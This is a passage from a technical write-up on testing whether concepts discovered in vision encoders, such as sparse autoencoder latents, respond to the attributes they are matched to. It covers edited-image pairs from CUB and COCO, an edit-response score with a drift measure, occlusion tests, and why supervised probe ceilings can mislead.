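When Klotz and colleagues matched the latents of a TopK SAE to COCO's labels, the four images that most activated the latent matched to "sports ball" were all tennis scenes. Two clearly showed a ball and a third had the label, but the fourth had neither the label nor a visible ball. The latent seems to respond to tennis, and it matches "sports ball" because tennis scenes usually include a ball.

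Scoring a match on held-out photographs doesn't distinguish a latent for balls from one for tennis, since tennis and balls appear together in those photographs too. Removing the ball from a picture while keeping the same court and player should switch off a latent for balls but not one for tennis. The test in this section uses many pairs of images that differ in one attribute, and checks whether the matched concept changes in the right direction.

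### Where the pairs come from

Changing one attribute is easy with rendered images, because each image in a dataset such as 3D Shapes already has matching images that differ only in, say, the object's colour.

Photographs rarely come in such pairs. *Do vision models know that three is three?* describes a way to approximate them by matching the embeddings of images with one value of an attribute to those of images with another, choosing the pairs that minimize the total distance within pairs. Even two handwritten digits usually differ in stroke width and style as well as in the attribute, and two photographs of birds differ in much more. The method also assumes that images with similar embeddings are alike in everything except the attribute. If a network's embeddings don't encode the background, the method could pair a gull at sea with a gull on a roof.

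The alternative is to generate the pictures. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) contains 38,400 pictures of CUB species with one attribute swapped, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. An image generator given that description tends to draw an ordinary blue jay. The team therefore generated two images together from the same random noise, one of the blue jay with a yellow crown and one of any bird with a yellow crown. In the early steps, they averaged the generator's predictions for the two images wherever these were similar. They then averaged less and less until the images developed separately, and discarded the second. Colours were the easiest to swap and patterns the hardest.

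To build SUB, researchers generated 500 images for each combination of species and attribute and kept the 50 that a vision-language model scored highest for showing the new attribute. After people checked samples, 768 combinations remained, covering 33 species and 32 attributes. For the attributes that SUB shares with the usual CUB list, human checkers agreed with 98.9% of the labels.

Bader and colleagues built SUB to test concept bottleneck models, and their results show that a model can be accurate on ordinary photographs yet often miss a changed attribute. A standard bottleneck model was 95.9% accurate on these attributes in CUB's test photographs. On SUB, it recognised the new attribute 40.8% of the time and still predicted the replaced one 48.4% of the time. A large version of CLIP, which chose among written descriptions of each body part, picked the new attribute 45.5% of the time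 and the old one 26.8% of the time. People picked the new one 92.4% of the time. CLIP's embeddings may still contain the new attribute, since this test depends on how well CLIP relates pictures to words.

Each image in SUB shows a newly generated bird, so there is no original to compare it with. Klotz and colleagues therefore made synCUB by editing real photographs. They gave the editing model FLUX.2 a photograph to change, a second photograph showing the target attribute, and an instruction to change nothing else. synCUB contains 2,933 pairs of original and edited images, covering 43 attributes. Each pair tests both the attribute added and the one it replaces, such as a striped belly replacing a solid one.

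Their second set, synCOCO, has 2,534 pairs in which FLUX.2 removed every instance of one kind of object from an everyday scene. The team didn't add objects, because a car inserted into a scene that had contained a table would often look absurd.

### How many of the edits are faulty

For both sets, Klotz and colleagues trained a classifier on the original photographs and used it to flag suspicious pairs. On synCUB, it flagged 54% of the 3,063 generated pairs. Four team members reviewed the flagged pairs and discarded 130. The team kept the unflagged pairs without checking each one.

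To estimate the remaining errors, they mixed 150 flagged and 150 unflagged pairs and reviewed them again without knowing which were which. They rejected 20.7% of the flagged pairs and 10.7% of the unflagged ones, and so put the residual error rate at roughly 10%. The true rate may be slightly higher. The first review had discarded only about 8% of the flagged pairs, so the second was stricter, and some of the already approved pairs are probably faulty too.

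Someone checked every pair kept in synCOCO. The check found that 36% of the pairs the classifier had passed were bad, mostly because part of the object was still there. The set has no pairs for the computer mouse category because no removal was good enough.

A faulty pair usually makes a good concept look worse, because a latent for stripes shouldn't respond if the edit didn't add stripes. If 10% of pairs are faulty, even a perfect concept would lose about a tenth of its score.

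### Scoring the response

Klotz and colleagues first match latents to attributes on the original photographs, with up to three latents per attribute. The attribute counts as "on" if any of its latents fires. For each edited pair, they calculate two changes:

δ_add = (state of the added attribute after the edit) − (its state before)

δ_rem = (state of the removed attribute after the edit) − (its state before)

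Each state is 1 for on and 0 for off. The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score, or TAPAScore, is

TAPAScore = average δ_add − average δ_rem

In this invented pair, the edit changes a bird's belly from solid to striped:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents for "striped belly" | 12 off, 87 off: **0** | 12 off, 87 on: **1** | δ_add = 1 |
| Latents for "solid belly" | 5 on, 40 on: **1** | 5 off, 40 on: **1** | δ_rem = 0 |

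The pair contributes 1 − 0 = 1. If latent 40 had also switched off, δ_rem would be −1 and the contribution would be 1 − (−1) = 2, the maximum. The synCOCO edits add nothing, so δ_add is zero and the maximum is 1. Because the maximums differ, scores on the two sets are not comparable.

The marsh-gull detector from the earlier example matched "hooked bill" very well, but it would score zero here if it still responded to the gull after the bill was edited. Untrained SAEs and random activations scored close to zero on both sets.

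The score doesn't measure response strength, so a latent that falls from 5 to 0.1 counts as unchanged. It also doesn't apply directly to PCA or CCE, because their scores have no natural "off" value. For those methods, one could report the share of pairs in which the concept's score moves in the right direction, which would be 50% by chance.

### Drift in the attributes that nobody edited

A positive TAPAScore doesn't prove that the latents responded to the intended change. Suppose the editor replaced each photograph with an unrelated one, and that perfect concepts for the two attributes are each active on 10% of photographs. Before the edit, the concept for the removed attribute is always active and the concept for the added attribute never is. After it, the average activation of the added attribute's concept has risen by 0.1 and that of the removed attribute's concept has fallen by 0.9,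 so the score is 0.1 − (−0.9) = 1.0, half the maximum.

Klotz and colleagues therefore also measure drift, which they call Δstay. For every attribute that the edit was supposed to leave alone, they record whether its state changed in either direction, and average the results:

Δstay = average of |state after − state before|

Drift was 0.21 on synCUB and 0.12 on synCOCO, so roughly four in five unedited attributes kept their state in the bird images and nearly nine in ten in the everyday scenes. This rules out most latents switching whenever someone edits the image.

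Whether 0.21 is low depends on how often the latents fire. A concept that fires on 10% of images would differ between two unrelated photographs 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), and one that fires on half of images would differ 50% of the time. A CUB photograph has about 32 of the 312 attributes, or 10%, so the drift on synCUB is hard to call small without knowing the firing rates. The human review makes wholesale changes to the birds unlikely, and some of the drift may be correct, since an edit that makes a breast yellow can also make the underparts yellow. Reporting the drift between randomly paired photographs beside the drift for edited pairs would provide a useful baseline.

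### A better match can go with a weaker response

The matching score and the edit response often disagreed about the best dictionary size. This table gives the results on birds, with up to three latents per attribute:

| SAE type | Matching, CLIP | Edit response, CLIP | Edit response, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Best at 2,048 latents | Peaked early, then fell sharply | Peaked at 256–512, then fell less |
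| BatchTopK | Best at 512 | Closely followed matching | Fairly stable |
| Matryoshka | Best at 256 | Closely followed matching | Best at the largest sizes |
| JumpReLU | Best at 4,096 | Fluctuated around a stable level | Peaked at 256–512, then fell moderately |

The TopK result on CLIP is the most worrying because choosing by matching score alone would lead to 2,048 latents, even though a much smaller dictionary responded better to edits.

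One likely explanation is that large dictionaries have room for more species detectors, which together can match "striped belly" well. None of them would fire if someone edited an image to add stripes to a different species.

The fixed quota of active latents may contribute too. With 32 active per image, the average latent fires on a quarter of images in a dictionary of 128, but on fewer than 1% in a dictionary of 4,096. In the larger dictionary, a latent that responds to a small painted stripe has to outrank many more latents to be among the 32. JumpReLU has no such quota, and its response on CLIP weakened less.

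However, the matching scores average over all 312 attributes, while the edits cover only 43, so part of the disagreement could come from the different lists. Computing matching scores for the 43 edited attributes alone would show whether it does.

On everyday scenes with CLIP, the edit response rose with dictionary size up to about 512 to 1,024 latents. It then declined for TopK and BatchTopK, while JumpReLU declined only at 4,096. The matching scores for these methods did not fall with it. Matryoshka kept improving up to 2,048, although its scores were lower overall. With DINOv2, the declines were again mild.

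Across all SAE types and sizes, better matches had stronger responses to the edits on the bird images. On the everyday scenes, the correlation between match quality and response was close to zero for groups of latents and negative for single latents. The edit test therefore adds information that refining the matching score is unlikely to provide.

Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes, which are a sensible starting point, but the best size depends on the SAE type, the network and the images. Anyone choosing a dictionary should calculate both scores at several sizes and pick one where both are near their best. Because this choice uses the labels, they should set aside some attributes and edited pairs for the final result.

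### Hiding the body part instead

The opposite test hides the part of the image that shows an attribute. If a concept responds to striped bellies, blurring the belly should lower the concept's score much more than blurring the head.

Even concepts trained with labels often fail this test. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) blacked out parts of CUB photographs and measured the change in each predicted attribute. In a standard bottleneck model, the prediction moved by 0.113 on average when they hid the relevant part and by 0.107 when they hid a different one. In one example, hiding the tail didn't change the predicted tail colour. The same type of model did better on simple drawings in which the shapes varied independently (0.500 against 0.052), so attributes that usually appear together are probably part of the cause. They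 can't be the whole cause, because a newer type of bottleneck model's predictions moved by nearly the same amount in both cases even on the drawings (0.380 against 0.355).

In October 2026, Saralajew and colleagues found something similar in a concept embedding model, a kind of bottleneck model that also passes extra information about each concept to its classifier. Blurring the relevant part lowered the concept's score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, and blurring a random area lowered it by half as much. Yet blurring the relevant part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, so the part clearly affected the classification, even though a person reading the concept scores would hardly have noticed that it was hidden.

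Their local model, which computes each attribute from a single small patch, responded more strongly. Its scores, which range from −1 to 1, fell by 0.437 on average, but by 0.755 for head attributes and only 0.135 for attributes of other parts. This fits the shortcut the model learned from species-level labels, which was to predict attributes of other parts from the head. The shortcut also affected wing attributes, for which the deciding patch lay near a wing in only 21% of cases with species-level labels and 39% with image-level labels.

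Saralajew and colleagues also compared attributes that share a description but belong to different parts, such as a yellow belly and a yellow breast. With species-level labels, the deciding patch was closer to the correct part 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Image-level labels raised this to 57%.

Discovered concepts could also rely on the wrong part, because heads and tails vary together across species. Neither team tested them this way, although CUB's recorded part locations would make it easy. The latents that Klotz and colleagues matched to "orange upperparts" are good candidates for such a test, because they responded most strongly to birds that were mostly orange underneath. Hiding such a bird's belly should switch the latents off, but hiding its back should not. An edit test might miss this error, since painting the back orange would probably activate the same latents.

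### Traces, side effects and attributes that resist editing

A concept may respond to traces of editing that people cannot see. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers to predict how an image had been processed from the embeddings of 47 networks. For some CLIP-type networks, the classifiers identified the level of JPEG compression, sharpening or resizing with more than 80% accuracy. Networks trained without labels or captions, such as DINOv2, generally retained less of this information. Some of the differences between CLIP and DINOv2 in the edit test may therefore come from traces of the editing process rather than from the changed attribute.

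A sham edit would help control for artifacts from the image editor. The editor could be told to redraw the same solid belly in the original photograph, so that both pictures in the pair have been edited. If the "striped" latent fires after the sham edit, it is responding to something other than stripes.

Edits can also have visible side effects. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) used object removal to compare how people and models describe scenes. In one picture, removing a television also removed the glow of a pink light on the wall. The study repeated its analysis with a second editing model of a very different design and measured how much each picture had changed outside the target area, and its main conclusions stayed the same. Both checks would also be suitable for an attribute test.

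Choosing an editor involves a compromise between carrying out the instruction and preserving the rest of the picture. *GEditBench v2* (2026) compared 16 editing models and found that some preserved the rest of the picture largely because they barely carried out the instruction. GPT Image 1.5 followed instructions best but was among the worst at preserving everything else. Versions of FLUX.2 fell between these extremes. In an attribute test, an editor that barely changes the attribute would make good concepts look unresponsive, while one that also changes other parts of the picture would increase drift.

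Size is especially hard to edit on its own. The survey *Instruction-based Image Editing* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to cut out the object, fill in the background and paste the object back at a new scale. The lighting, shadows and edges then have to match. CUB's size labels add another difficulty because they refer to the bird's real size. A sparrow that fills more of the frame may just be closer to the camera, so an editor would have to change its size relative to the branch or leaves around it.

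Hiding a part doesn't work for testing size either. Saralajew and colleagues left overall size, overall shape and primary colour out of their tests of body parts because these attributes don't belong to any single part. Rendered images are the safest option for size, since the program can redraw the same scene with a larger object and correct shadows.

Pattern attributes are easier to isolate but hard to generate, and this affects which ones are tested. Bader and colleagues began with 45 attributes that a vision-language model could recognise with at least 90% accuracy, and Klotz and colleagues started from the same list. Subtle attributes are therefore likely to be missing from both sets. The published TAPAScores average over all the edited attributes, so they don't show whether latents for colours respond more reliably than latents for stripes and spots.

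## When even a supervised probe scores low

When a linear probe trained on the labels scores low, the cause is a problem with the labels, the network or the probe's own training data, not with any discovery method.

When Stein and colleagues tested bird sizes with CLIP, the attribute mean's ROC-AUC was 1.000 for small birds, 0.923 for medium ones and 0.847 for large ones. The medium birds' lower score could be explained if the embeddings arranged birds along a line from small to large, because medium birds would lie in the middle and no direction could rank them above both small and large ones. But large birds would lie at an end, just as small ones do, so their low score needs another explanation.

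### Telling a label problem from a network problem

| Check | Result that points to the labels | Result that points to the network |
|---|---|---|
| A careful second person relabels a sample | The new labels often disagree with the old ones | The labels agree, but the probe still fails |
| The same probe on a second network | Both networks score low | The second network scores high |
| The same probe on an earlier layer | Every layer scores low | An earlier layer scores high |
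| A new probe on clean rendered images, with the same network | High there, low on photographs | Low there too |

The checks on other networks and layers need no new labels, so it makes sense to run them first. Relabelling takes more work but shows most clearly whether the labels are at fault. Suppose a probe for striped bellies has an F1 of 0.60. If a careful second person labels the same images and scores 0.63 against the original labels, the labels account for nearly all of the shortfall. If that person scores 0.90, the labels are mostly fine and the problem is in the network or the probe.

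Each of these checks can mislead. Two networks may both score low because they trained in similar ways. A high score on rendered images shows that the probe works, but it is weak evidence in the network's favour, since Kutluozen and colleagues could read the colour and size of plain objects even from an untrained network.

A supervised probe can also score low because it had too few training examples or too many wrong labels. Across eight networks, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues found that probes needed few examples for concepts relevant to the network's task. Probes for other concepts needed more examples and were still markedly worse. One can train the probe on a quarter, half and all of the photographs, and if its score is still rising at the end, more labeled photographs would raise it further. The same team found that accuracy fell much faster once more than 30% of the training labels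 were wrong.

### Why size, pattern and small parts are hard to label

"Large" can mean large for a bird, large for a gull or large in the picture. The last of these depends on the camera as much as on the bird, as *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (2019) sets out:

apparent size = focal length × real size / distance

CUB's size labels refer to the real bird, in bands such as 5 to 9 inches for small, 9 to 16 for medium and 16 to 32 for large. Workers can't measure a bird in a photograph, because a 15-centimetre sparrow 3 metres from the camera looks as long as a 60-centimetre gull 12 metres away. They have to judge its size from the surroundings or by recognising the kind of bird. The bands also put birds of 15 and 17 inches in different groups, although no one could tell them apart by size.

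This suggests two explanations for the falling ceiling. Workers may have mislabelled more of the large birds, which we could check against the species lengths in a field guide. Or the labels may be right, but the large birds may vary too much for their average embedding to represent any of them well. Gulls, ravens and mallards, for example, have little in common except size. In that case, a linear probe might do much better than the attribute mean.

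A probe can also score low because its inputs carry little information about the attribute. In *Seeing What Tastes Good*, Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025) trained probes for 278 attributes of 1,854 kinds of object, and the attribute "different sizes" scored worst across their models. This attribute describes how much examples of an object vary, so no single picture can show it. The team also averaged the embeddings of all the pictures of each object, which removes most of the variation that a probe would need. The low score therefore doesn't prove that networks are bad at size.

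Pattern words can overlap in meaning. A song sparrow's breast has brown streaks that run together into a spot in the middle. CUB offers "solid", "spotted", "striped" and "multi-coloured", and a worker could defend any of the last three. The network's input may also show less detail than the worker saw. If a bird is 75 pixels long in an image shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, its belly might be 30 pixels across, and narrow bars blur into grey. Cropping around the bird before shrinking the image would show whether low resolution is the cause.

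Small parts are often hidden, and CUB's two sets of labels agree less about them. Since CUB records which parts are visible, one can train and score the probe only on photographs that show the part. A clear rise in the score would mean that hidden parts had been lowering it.

Annotators also miss more when the list of labels is long. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 people to mark which concepts were present in pictures of scenes. People found 72% of the concepts present when given a list of 8, but only 57% when given a list of 32. CUB has 312 attributes, but long lists can't explain most of its errors, because its workers more often marked an attribute that was absent than missed one that was present.

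### What people could recognise in generated scenes

*Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space* (Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues, 2021) fits the idea that size words are harder to pin down than colour words. The study used BigGAN, a network that turns a list of random numbers into a picture of, for example, a kitchen or a lake. Moving the list in some direction changes the picture. Workers described 5,120 such changes in their own words, and the team used the descriptions to calculate one direction per word, such as "green" or "smaller".

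People checked the directions by looking at an original picture and four altered versions, then picking the one that showed a given word. The table below gives the share of correct answers for the 20 most frequent words in each of four kinds of scene. The classifier in the last column had the easier task of distinguishing the word's direction from another direction chosen at random.

| Kind of word | People (chance 0.25) | Linear classifier (chance 0.50) |
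|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Objects | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Geometry, including size and position | 0.47 | 0.72 |

In pictures of cottages, everyone recognised "green", but only 47% of answers were right for "larger" and 53% for "smaller".

The result only partly applies to image classifiers. All but one of the attributes describe colour or light, so the study compares colour with geometry and includes almost no evidence about patterns. A low score could also come from the generator, which may be unable to change size without changing other things. "Larger" in a picture of a cottage could also refer to the house, the garden or the whole view.

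The classifier's scores suggest that this vagueness accounts for some of the difficulty. On a scale where chance is 0 and perfect is 1, people reached 0.72 on attributes and 0.29 on geometry, while the classifier reached 0.66 and 0.44. The changes in geometry were easier to detect than the human answers suggest. The two tasks differ, so this is only a hint, but it is reason to check the size labels before attributing a low probe score to the network.

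### Texture, shape and colour in trained classifiers

For several years, the usual view was that ImageNet classifiers rely on texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos and Michaelis, 2018) introduced this view, using images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Shown a cat with the skin of an elephant, a ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%. People mostly classified the images by shape. A ResNet-50 trained on a version of ImageNet with altered textures also relied on shape.

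A classifier can favor one property in its answers and still encode the other in its embeddings. *Shape or Texture* (2021) estimated how many dimensions of ResNet-50's last embedding encode each one. After ordinary training, 14% of the dimensions encoded shape and 40% encoded texture. After training on the altered images, 26% encoded shape and 23% encoded texture. The share of answers that followed shape rose much more steeply, from 22% to 81%.

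In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), a linear classifier identified shape from AlexNet's convolutional layers more accurately than texture (78% against 66%), although AlexNet's own classifications favoured texture. Near the end of ResNet-50, texture was easier to identify than shape (81% against 66%). In both networks, shape became harder to identify in the last steps before the output. An attribute test on the final embedding may therefore set too low an upper limit on how well shape can be recovered from the network.

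Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the preference itself in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the borrowed texture also filled the background and brought colour and pieces of outline with it. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one property at a time and measured how much of the original accuracy remained. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into tiles and shuffled them, using 9 tiles for overall shape and 36 for local shape. They smoothed pictures to weaken texture and turned them grey to remove colour.

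| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The older ResNet-50 depended heavily on local shape, while CLIP's results were very close to people's. The comparison between shape and texture isn't quite fair, because smoothing left about half of the texture by the team's measure, while shuffling 36 tiles left less than a fifth of the shape, so texture probably matters more than the table indicates. The difference between older and newer networks is more convincing, since every network was tested on the same altered pictures.

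The features a network relies on also depend on the kind of images it was trained on. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on medical images relied more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images more on texture. Among image classifiers in general, Oliveira, Marques and Oliveira (2023), in *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision*, found that the more accurate ones relied more on shape. Networks with more units for shape tended to have fewer for texture, so patterns could be harder to find in a more accurate classifier.

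### When several properties predict the class

Real classes usually differ in colour, shape and texture at once, which makes it hard to see how training affects each. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, avoided this by drawing 100,000 images in which ten shapes, ten colours and ten textures appeared in every combination. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to classify the images by one property, then used probes to decode all three. Probe accuracy for the trained property was higher than in an untrained network, unless it was already perfect there. Accuracy for the other two properties was lower than in the untrained network but still above chance.

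They then made two properties predict the class equally well, and the networks mostly kept one of them. The networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, which matched how easily a probe could read each property from an untrained network. The other property sometimes became harder to read than before training, even though it predicted the class perfectly. In some other experiments, the networks kept an easier property at the expense of a harder one that predicted the class more reliably.

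A bird classifier may also discard attributes it does not need. If yellow plumage is enough to identify a goldfinch, training gives the network little reason to encode the bars on the bird's wings. A supervised probe could then score low on wing pattern because the classifier discarded it, and a probe on a general-purpose encoder might well score higher on the same photographs. It is unclear how strong this effect is for real birds, because many species share their colours with others and differ mainly in pattern.

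The order of colour, shape and texture seems to conflict with the cat and elephant result, where texture beat shape. This may be partly because the elephant's skin supplied colour as well as texture. The textures in the drawn images were also artificial, so the order may not hold for feathers or fur.

### Cropping and object scale

Training recipes usually alter each photograph at random, and some of these changes affect attributes directly. The most common one cuts out part of the picture and enlarges it to the network's input size. A typical setting allows crops as small as 8% of the picture's area, which make a bird look about 3.5 times as long. The bird's label stays the same, so training doesn't reward the network for detecting how much of the frame the bird fills. Cropping obscures a bird's real size less, because the bird stays the same size relative to the branch it sits on.

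The embeddings retain some information about apparent size. Graziani, Lompech and colleagues (2021), in *On the Scale Invariance in State of the Art CNNs*, measured the share of the picture that the bird's bounding box filled in 441 photographs of albatrosses. They then tried to predict this share from InceptionV3's embeddings with a linear regression. A negative R² means that the predictions are worse than always guessing the average.

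| Place in InceptionV3 | R² on new photographs |
|---|---|
| Third block | −3.12 |
| Fourth block | 0.59 |
| Seventh block | 0.79 |
| Ninth block | 0.84 |
| Eleventh and last block | 0.54 |
| Class scores | −0.12 |

The earliest layers fail because each of their units covers too small a part of the picture. The information then builds up through the network and largely disappears just before the output. Results were similar for ResNet-50 and for photographs of racing cars and kites. With random weights, InceptionV3 never scored above 0.08, so its training must have created this information. Dropping the layers after the ninth block also improved the network's estimates of the size of cell nuclei in tissue images, reducing the average error from 82 pixels to 55.

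This is a strong reason to try an earlier layer whenever a supervised probe for a size attribute scores low. But it applies only to apparent size, and the team fitted each regression to a single kind of object. A probe for CUB's "large" has to work across 200 species and at any camera distance.

Graziani and colleagues also found that the embeddings contain information about the dimensions of the input image, because the network pads the image at its edges. A regression could recover the dimensions even when the images were pure noise. If photographs of large birds entered the network at a different size from the others, a probe could score well on "large" without any information about birds, so all photographs should have the same dimensions.

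A network can retain information about size and still use the same direction for a part at every size. According to *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings* (2021), networks represent the same part similarly at different sizes, from early layers onwards. A discovered concept for beaks will therefore probably respond to both small and large beaks, and "large beak" would need a second concept for size.

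### Colour changes during training

Colour jitter, another common alteration, randomly changes a picture's brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. If a yellow bird turns slightly green and keeps its label, the exact shade becomes less useful for predicting the label. The effect should be greatest for attributes that differ only slightly in hue, such as "buff" and "yellow", and smallest for black and white.

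Colour is easy to read from DINOv2's embeddings, even though its training seems more likely than CLIP's to remove it. DINOv2 is trained to give similar embeddings to differently altered crops of a picture, and the alterations include colour jitter and turning some crops grey. CLIP's original recipe used only random crops. In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) trained probes to name the typical colour of an object, such as yellow for a banana, out of ten colours. On colour photographs, the probes were right for 71% of objects with the smallest DINOv2 and 81% with the largest, while always guessing the most common colour would score 14%. Ten basic colours are a coarse test, so jitter may still blur finer distinctions.

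A direct test is to shift the hue of the test photographs by known amounts and record how much the probe's score changes. If the score barely changes between yellow and green, the network has probably lost the distinction.

### Low scores across whole lists of attributes

Sometimes a supervised probe scores low on nearly all of a dataset's labelled concepts. In 2023, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that CUB's attributes were far harder to learn than its species, and that concepts in scene images were also harder to learn than the scenes they should explain. The median average precision, adjusted for frequency, was 7.6% for the scene concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. The class "bathroom" scored 43%, but "toilet" scored 40%, "shower" 19% and "bathtub" 11%. It therefore seems unlikely that the network recognised bathrooms by first recognising bathtubs.

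The concept scores came from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. The team also tried a network trained on scenes and found no significant difference. By the second check in the table above, this suggests that the low scores are due to the labels or the concepts themselves rather than one network's training. But both networks were ordinary classifiers, so they may have discarded the same information.

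Later encoders do better than ordinary classifiers on a different list. Oneata and colleagues measured F1 minus the score expected from guessing at each attribute's frequency, averaged over all their attributes, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Network | Training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | None (random weights) | 15 |
| MaxViT | 1,000 ImageNet classes | 29 |
| MaxViT | The larger ImageNet-21K | 43 |
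| DINOv2 | Images only | 45 |
| CLIP | Images and captions | 48 |
| SigLIP | Images and captions | 50 |

The two MaxViT rows are the most useful for testing classifiers because they share an architecture, and the larger set of images and classes raised the score by half. A low ceiling on a classifier with few classes may therefore be due more to the classifier than to the attribute. GPT-4o wrote the labels once per kind of object, so the scores are more like those for species-level bird labels than those for labels of individual birds.

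Oneata and colleagues also compared ten types of attribute and found that category membership (such as "is a mammal"), motion and taste were the easiest to predict. Photographs don't show how something tastes, so a high score may not mean that the probe detects the attribute itself.

### When the ceiling is misleadingly high

The taste attributes in that study were "tastes good" and "tastes sweet". Everything that has them is food, which is easy to recognise, so a probe can score well without detecting taste. Oneata and colleagues checked how common this is and found that, with CLIP, an attribute's score had a correlation of 0.59 with the share of its objects that belong to a single broad category. A CLIP probe for "has 4 legs" also labelled tablecloths as positive, probably because tables appear under them.

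Class names can create the same illusion when CLIP matches images to written descriptions. Zang, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Vision-Language Models Learn Discoverable Visual Concepts*, found that CLIP seemed to recognise fine details of a California gull only when the descriptions included the bird's name. When descriptions included class names, shuffling them among classes while keeping each name in place hardly changed CLIP's accuracy on six image sets. A ceiling based on such prompts would mostly measure how well CLIP matches images to species names.

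Chen and colleagues showed that a probe can name an object's colour from a grey photograph, so even an attribute as visible as colour may not be a safe test case. They collected up to five pictures each of 708 kinds of object and turned them grey. They also made a second version with more even brightness, so that light and dark areas would provide fewer clues. No object in the probe's training set appeared in its test set.

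| DINOv2 | In colour | Grey | Grey, brightness evened out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 71.1% | 46.2% | 41.8% |
| Largest | 80.6% | 51.8% | 48.0% |

With the largest DINOv2, the probe achieved 57% of its gain over always guessing the most common colour even when the pictures were grey. To check that no real colour had leaked through, Chen and colleagues also used recoloured pictures, such as one of a blue strawberry. Once these were turned grey, the probe couldn't recover the painted colour, but it could still recover the object's usual colour.

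This is probably because the embedding encodes the kind of object, and similar objects often have similar colours. In the later layers of four of the five encoders, about 55% to 65% of the colour probe's predictions matched the usual colour of the object a second probe predicted, even when the second probe was wrong. The match is far from complete, so texture, material or other clues may also contribute.

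The problem could be worse with birds. Chen and colleagues tested on kinds of object that were absent from the probe's training data, whereas an ordinary CUB split has the same species in the training and test sets. A probe can learn that goldfinches have yellow breasts and then predict the attribute correctly for a grey goldfinch. This would raise the ceiling for "yellow breast" above what a concept for the colour alone could reach, making a good discovery method look worse than it is.

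Training and testing a second probe on grey copies of the photographs would show how far the first probe's score depends on cues other than breast colour. If the first probe scores 0.90 in colour and the second scores 0.80 in grey, the ceiling mostly measures what kind of bird is in the picture. Scoring the colour probe within single species, or on pictures with an edited breast colour, would then give a ceiling that depends on the colour itself.

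## When a probe finds the attribute and the method does not

Suppose a linear probe predicts "striped breast" with an F1 of 0.80, but the best discovered concept reaches only 0.40. The embeddings evidently contain something that predicts the label, so the discovery method or the matching probably causes the gap.

The concept's top photographs are still worth checking first. When Klotz and colleagues checked them for "striped breast", all four fitted the description, but one showed only part of the pattern and another had an obviously wrong label. Errors like these can lower both scores and also widen the gap between them, because only a probe can learn the labellers' habits.

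### The attribute accounts for little of the variance

Methods that reconstruct or cluster embeddings are fitted to reduce total squared error, which falls most when they capture the largest differences between embeddings. But a probe can use a direction along which embeddings barely vary, as long as that variation follows the labels.

In this invented example, the first number in each embedding encodes shape and the second encodes colour:

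| Object | Embedding | After removing the shape direction |
|---|---|---|
| Red cube | (3, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Blue cube | (3, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Red sphere | (−3, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Blue sphere | (−3, −1) | (0, −1) |

A probe can predict both shape and colour perfectly, but shape accounts for 90% of the variance. If k-means has to split the four objects into two clusters, grouping by shape leaves each object at a distance of 1 from its cluster centre, for a total squared error of 4. Grouping by colour leaves each at a distance of 3, for a total of 36, so k-means returns cubes and spheres. After the shape direction is removed, grouping by colour has an error of 0 and grouping by shape still has an error of 4, so k-means returns red and blue. CCE removes the directions it has found after every round.

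Using more clusters doesn't solve the problem. With four, each combination of colour and shape gets its own cluster, and the centre for red cubes points along (3, 1). Its cosine similarity is 1.0 to the red cube, 0.8 to the blue cube, −0.8 to the red sphere and −1.0 to the blue sphere. Ranking by similarity therefore identifies "cube" and "red cube" perfectly, but its ROC-AUC for "red" is only 0.75 because the blue cube ranks above the red sphere.

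With three colours and three shapes, a concept that ranks objects by shape first and colour second would have an ROC-AUC of 0.78 for its colour. Stein and colleagues found a similar score, 0.75 to 0.77, when they tested clustering on CLIP's embeddings of CLEVR objects, which is consistent with shape dominating the variance. PCA's success with both attributes also fits this explanation, since each new component must be at right angles to the earlier ones, which has much the same effect as removing a subspace.

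The explanation is still a guess, because Stein and colleagues don't report how much variance each attribute accounts for. It also doesn't cover their vision transformer, where clustering did poorly on shapes as well as colours.

An attribute can be important to a network even if it accounts for only a small share of the variance. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a small network trained to give two answers about a list of zeros and ones. The easy answer copied one of the inputs, and the hard one was whether the sum of four inputs was odd. The network gave both answers perfectly on new lists, but the easy one accounted for far more of the variance in its last hidden layer. *Representation biases* (2025) reports that in a network of this kind, the easy answer accounts for over 50% of the variance and the hard one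 for around 5%. By a standard measure of similarity, a network trained on both tasks also looked almost like one trained on the easy task alone. A discovery method could well overlook the hard answer too.

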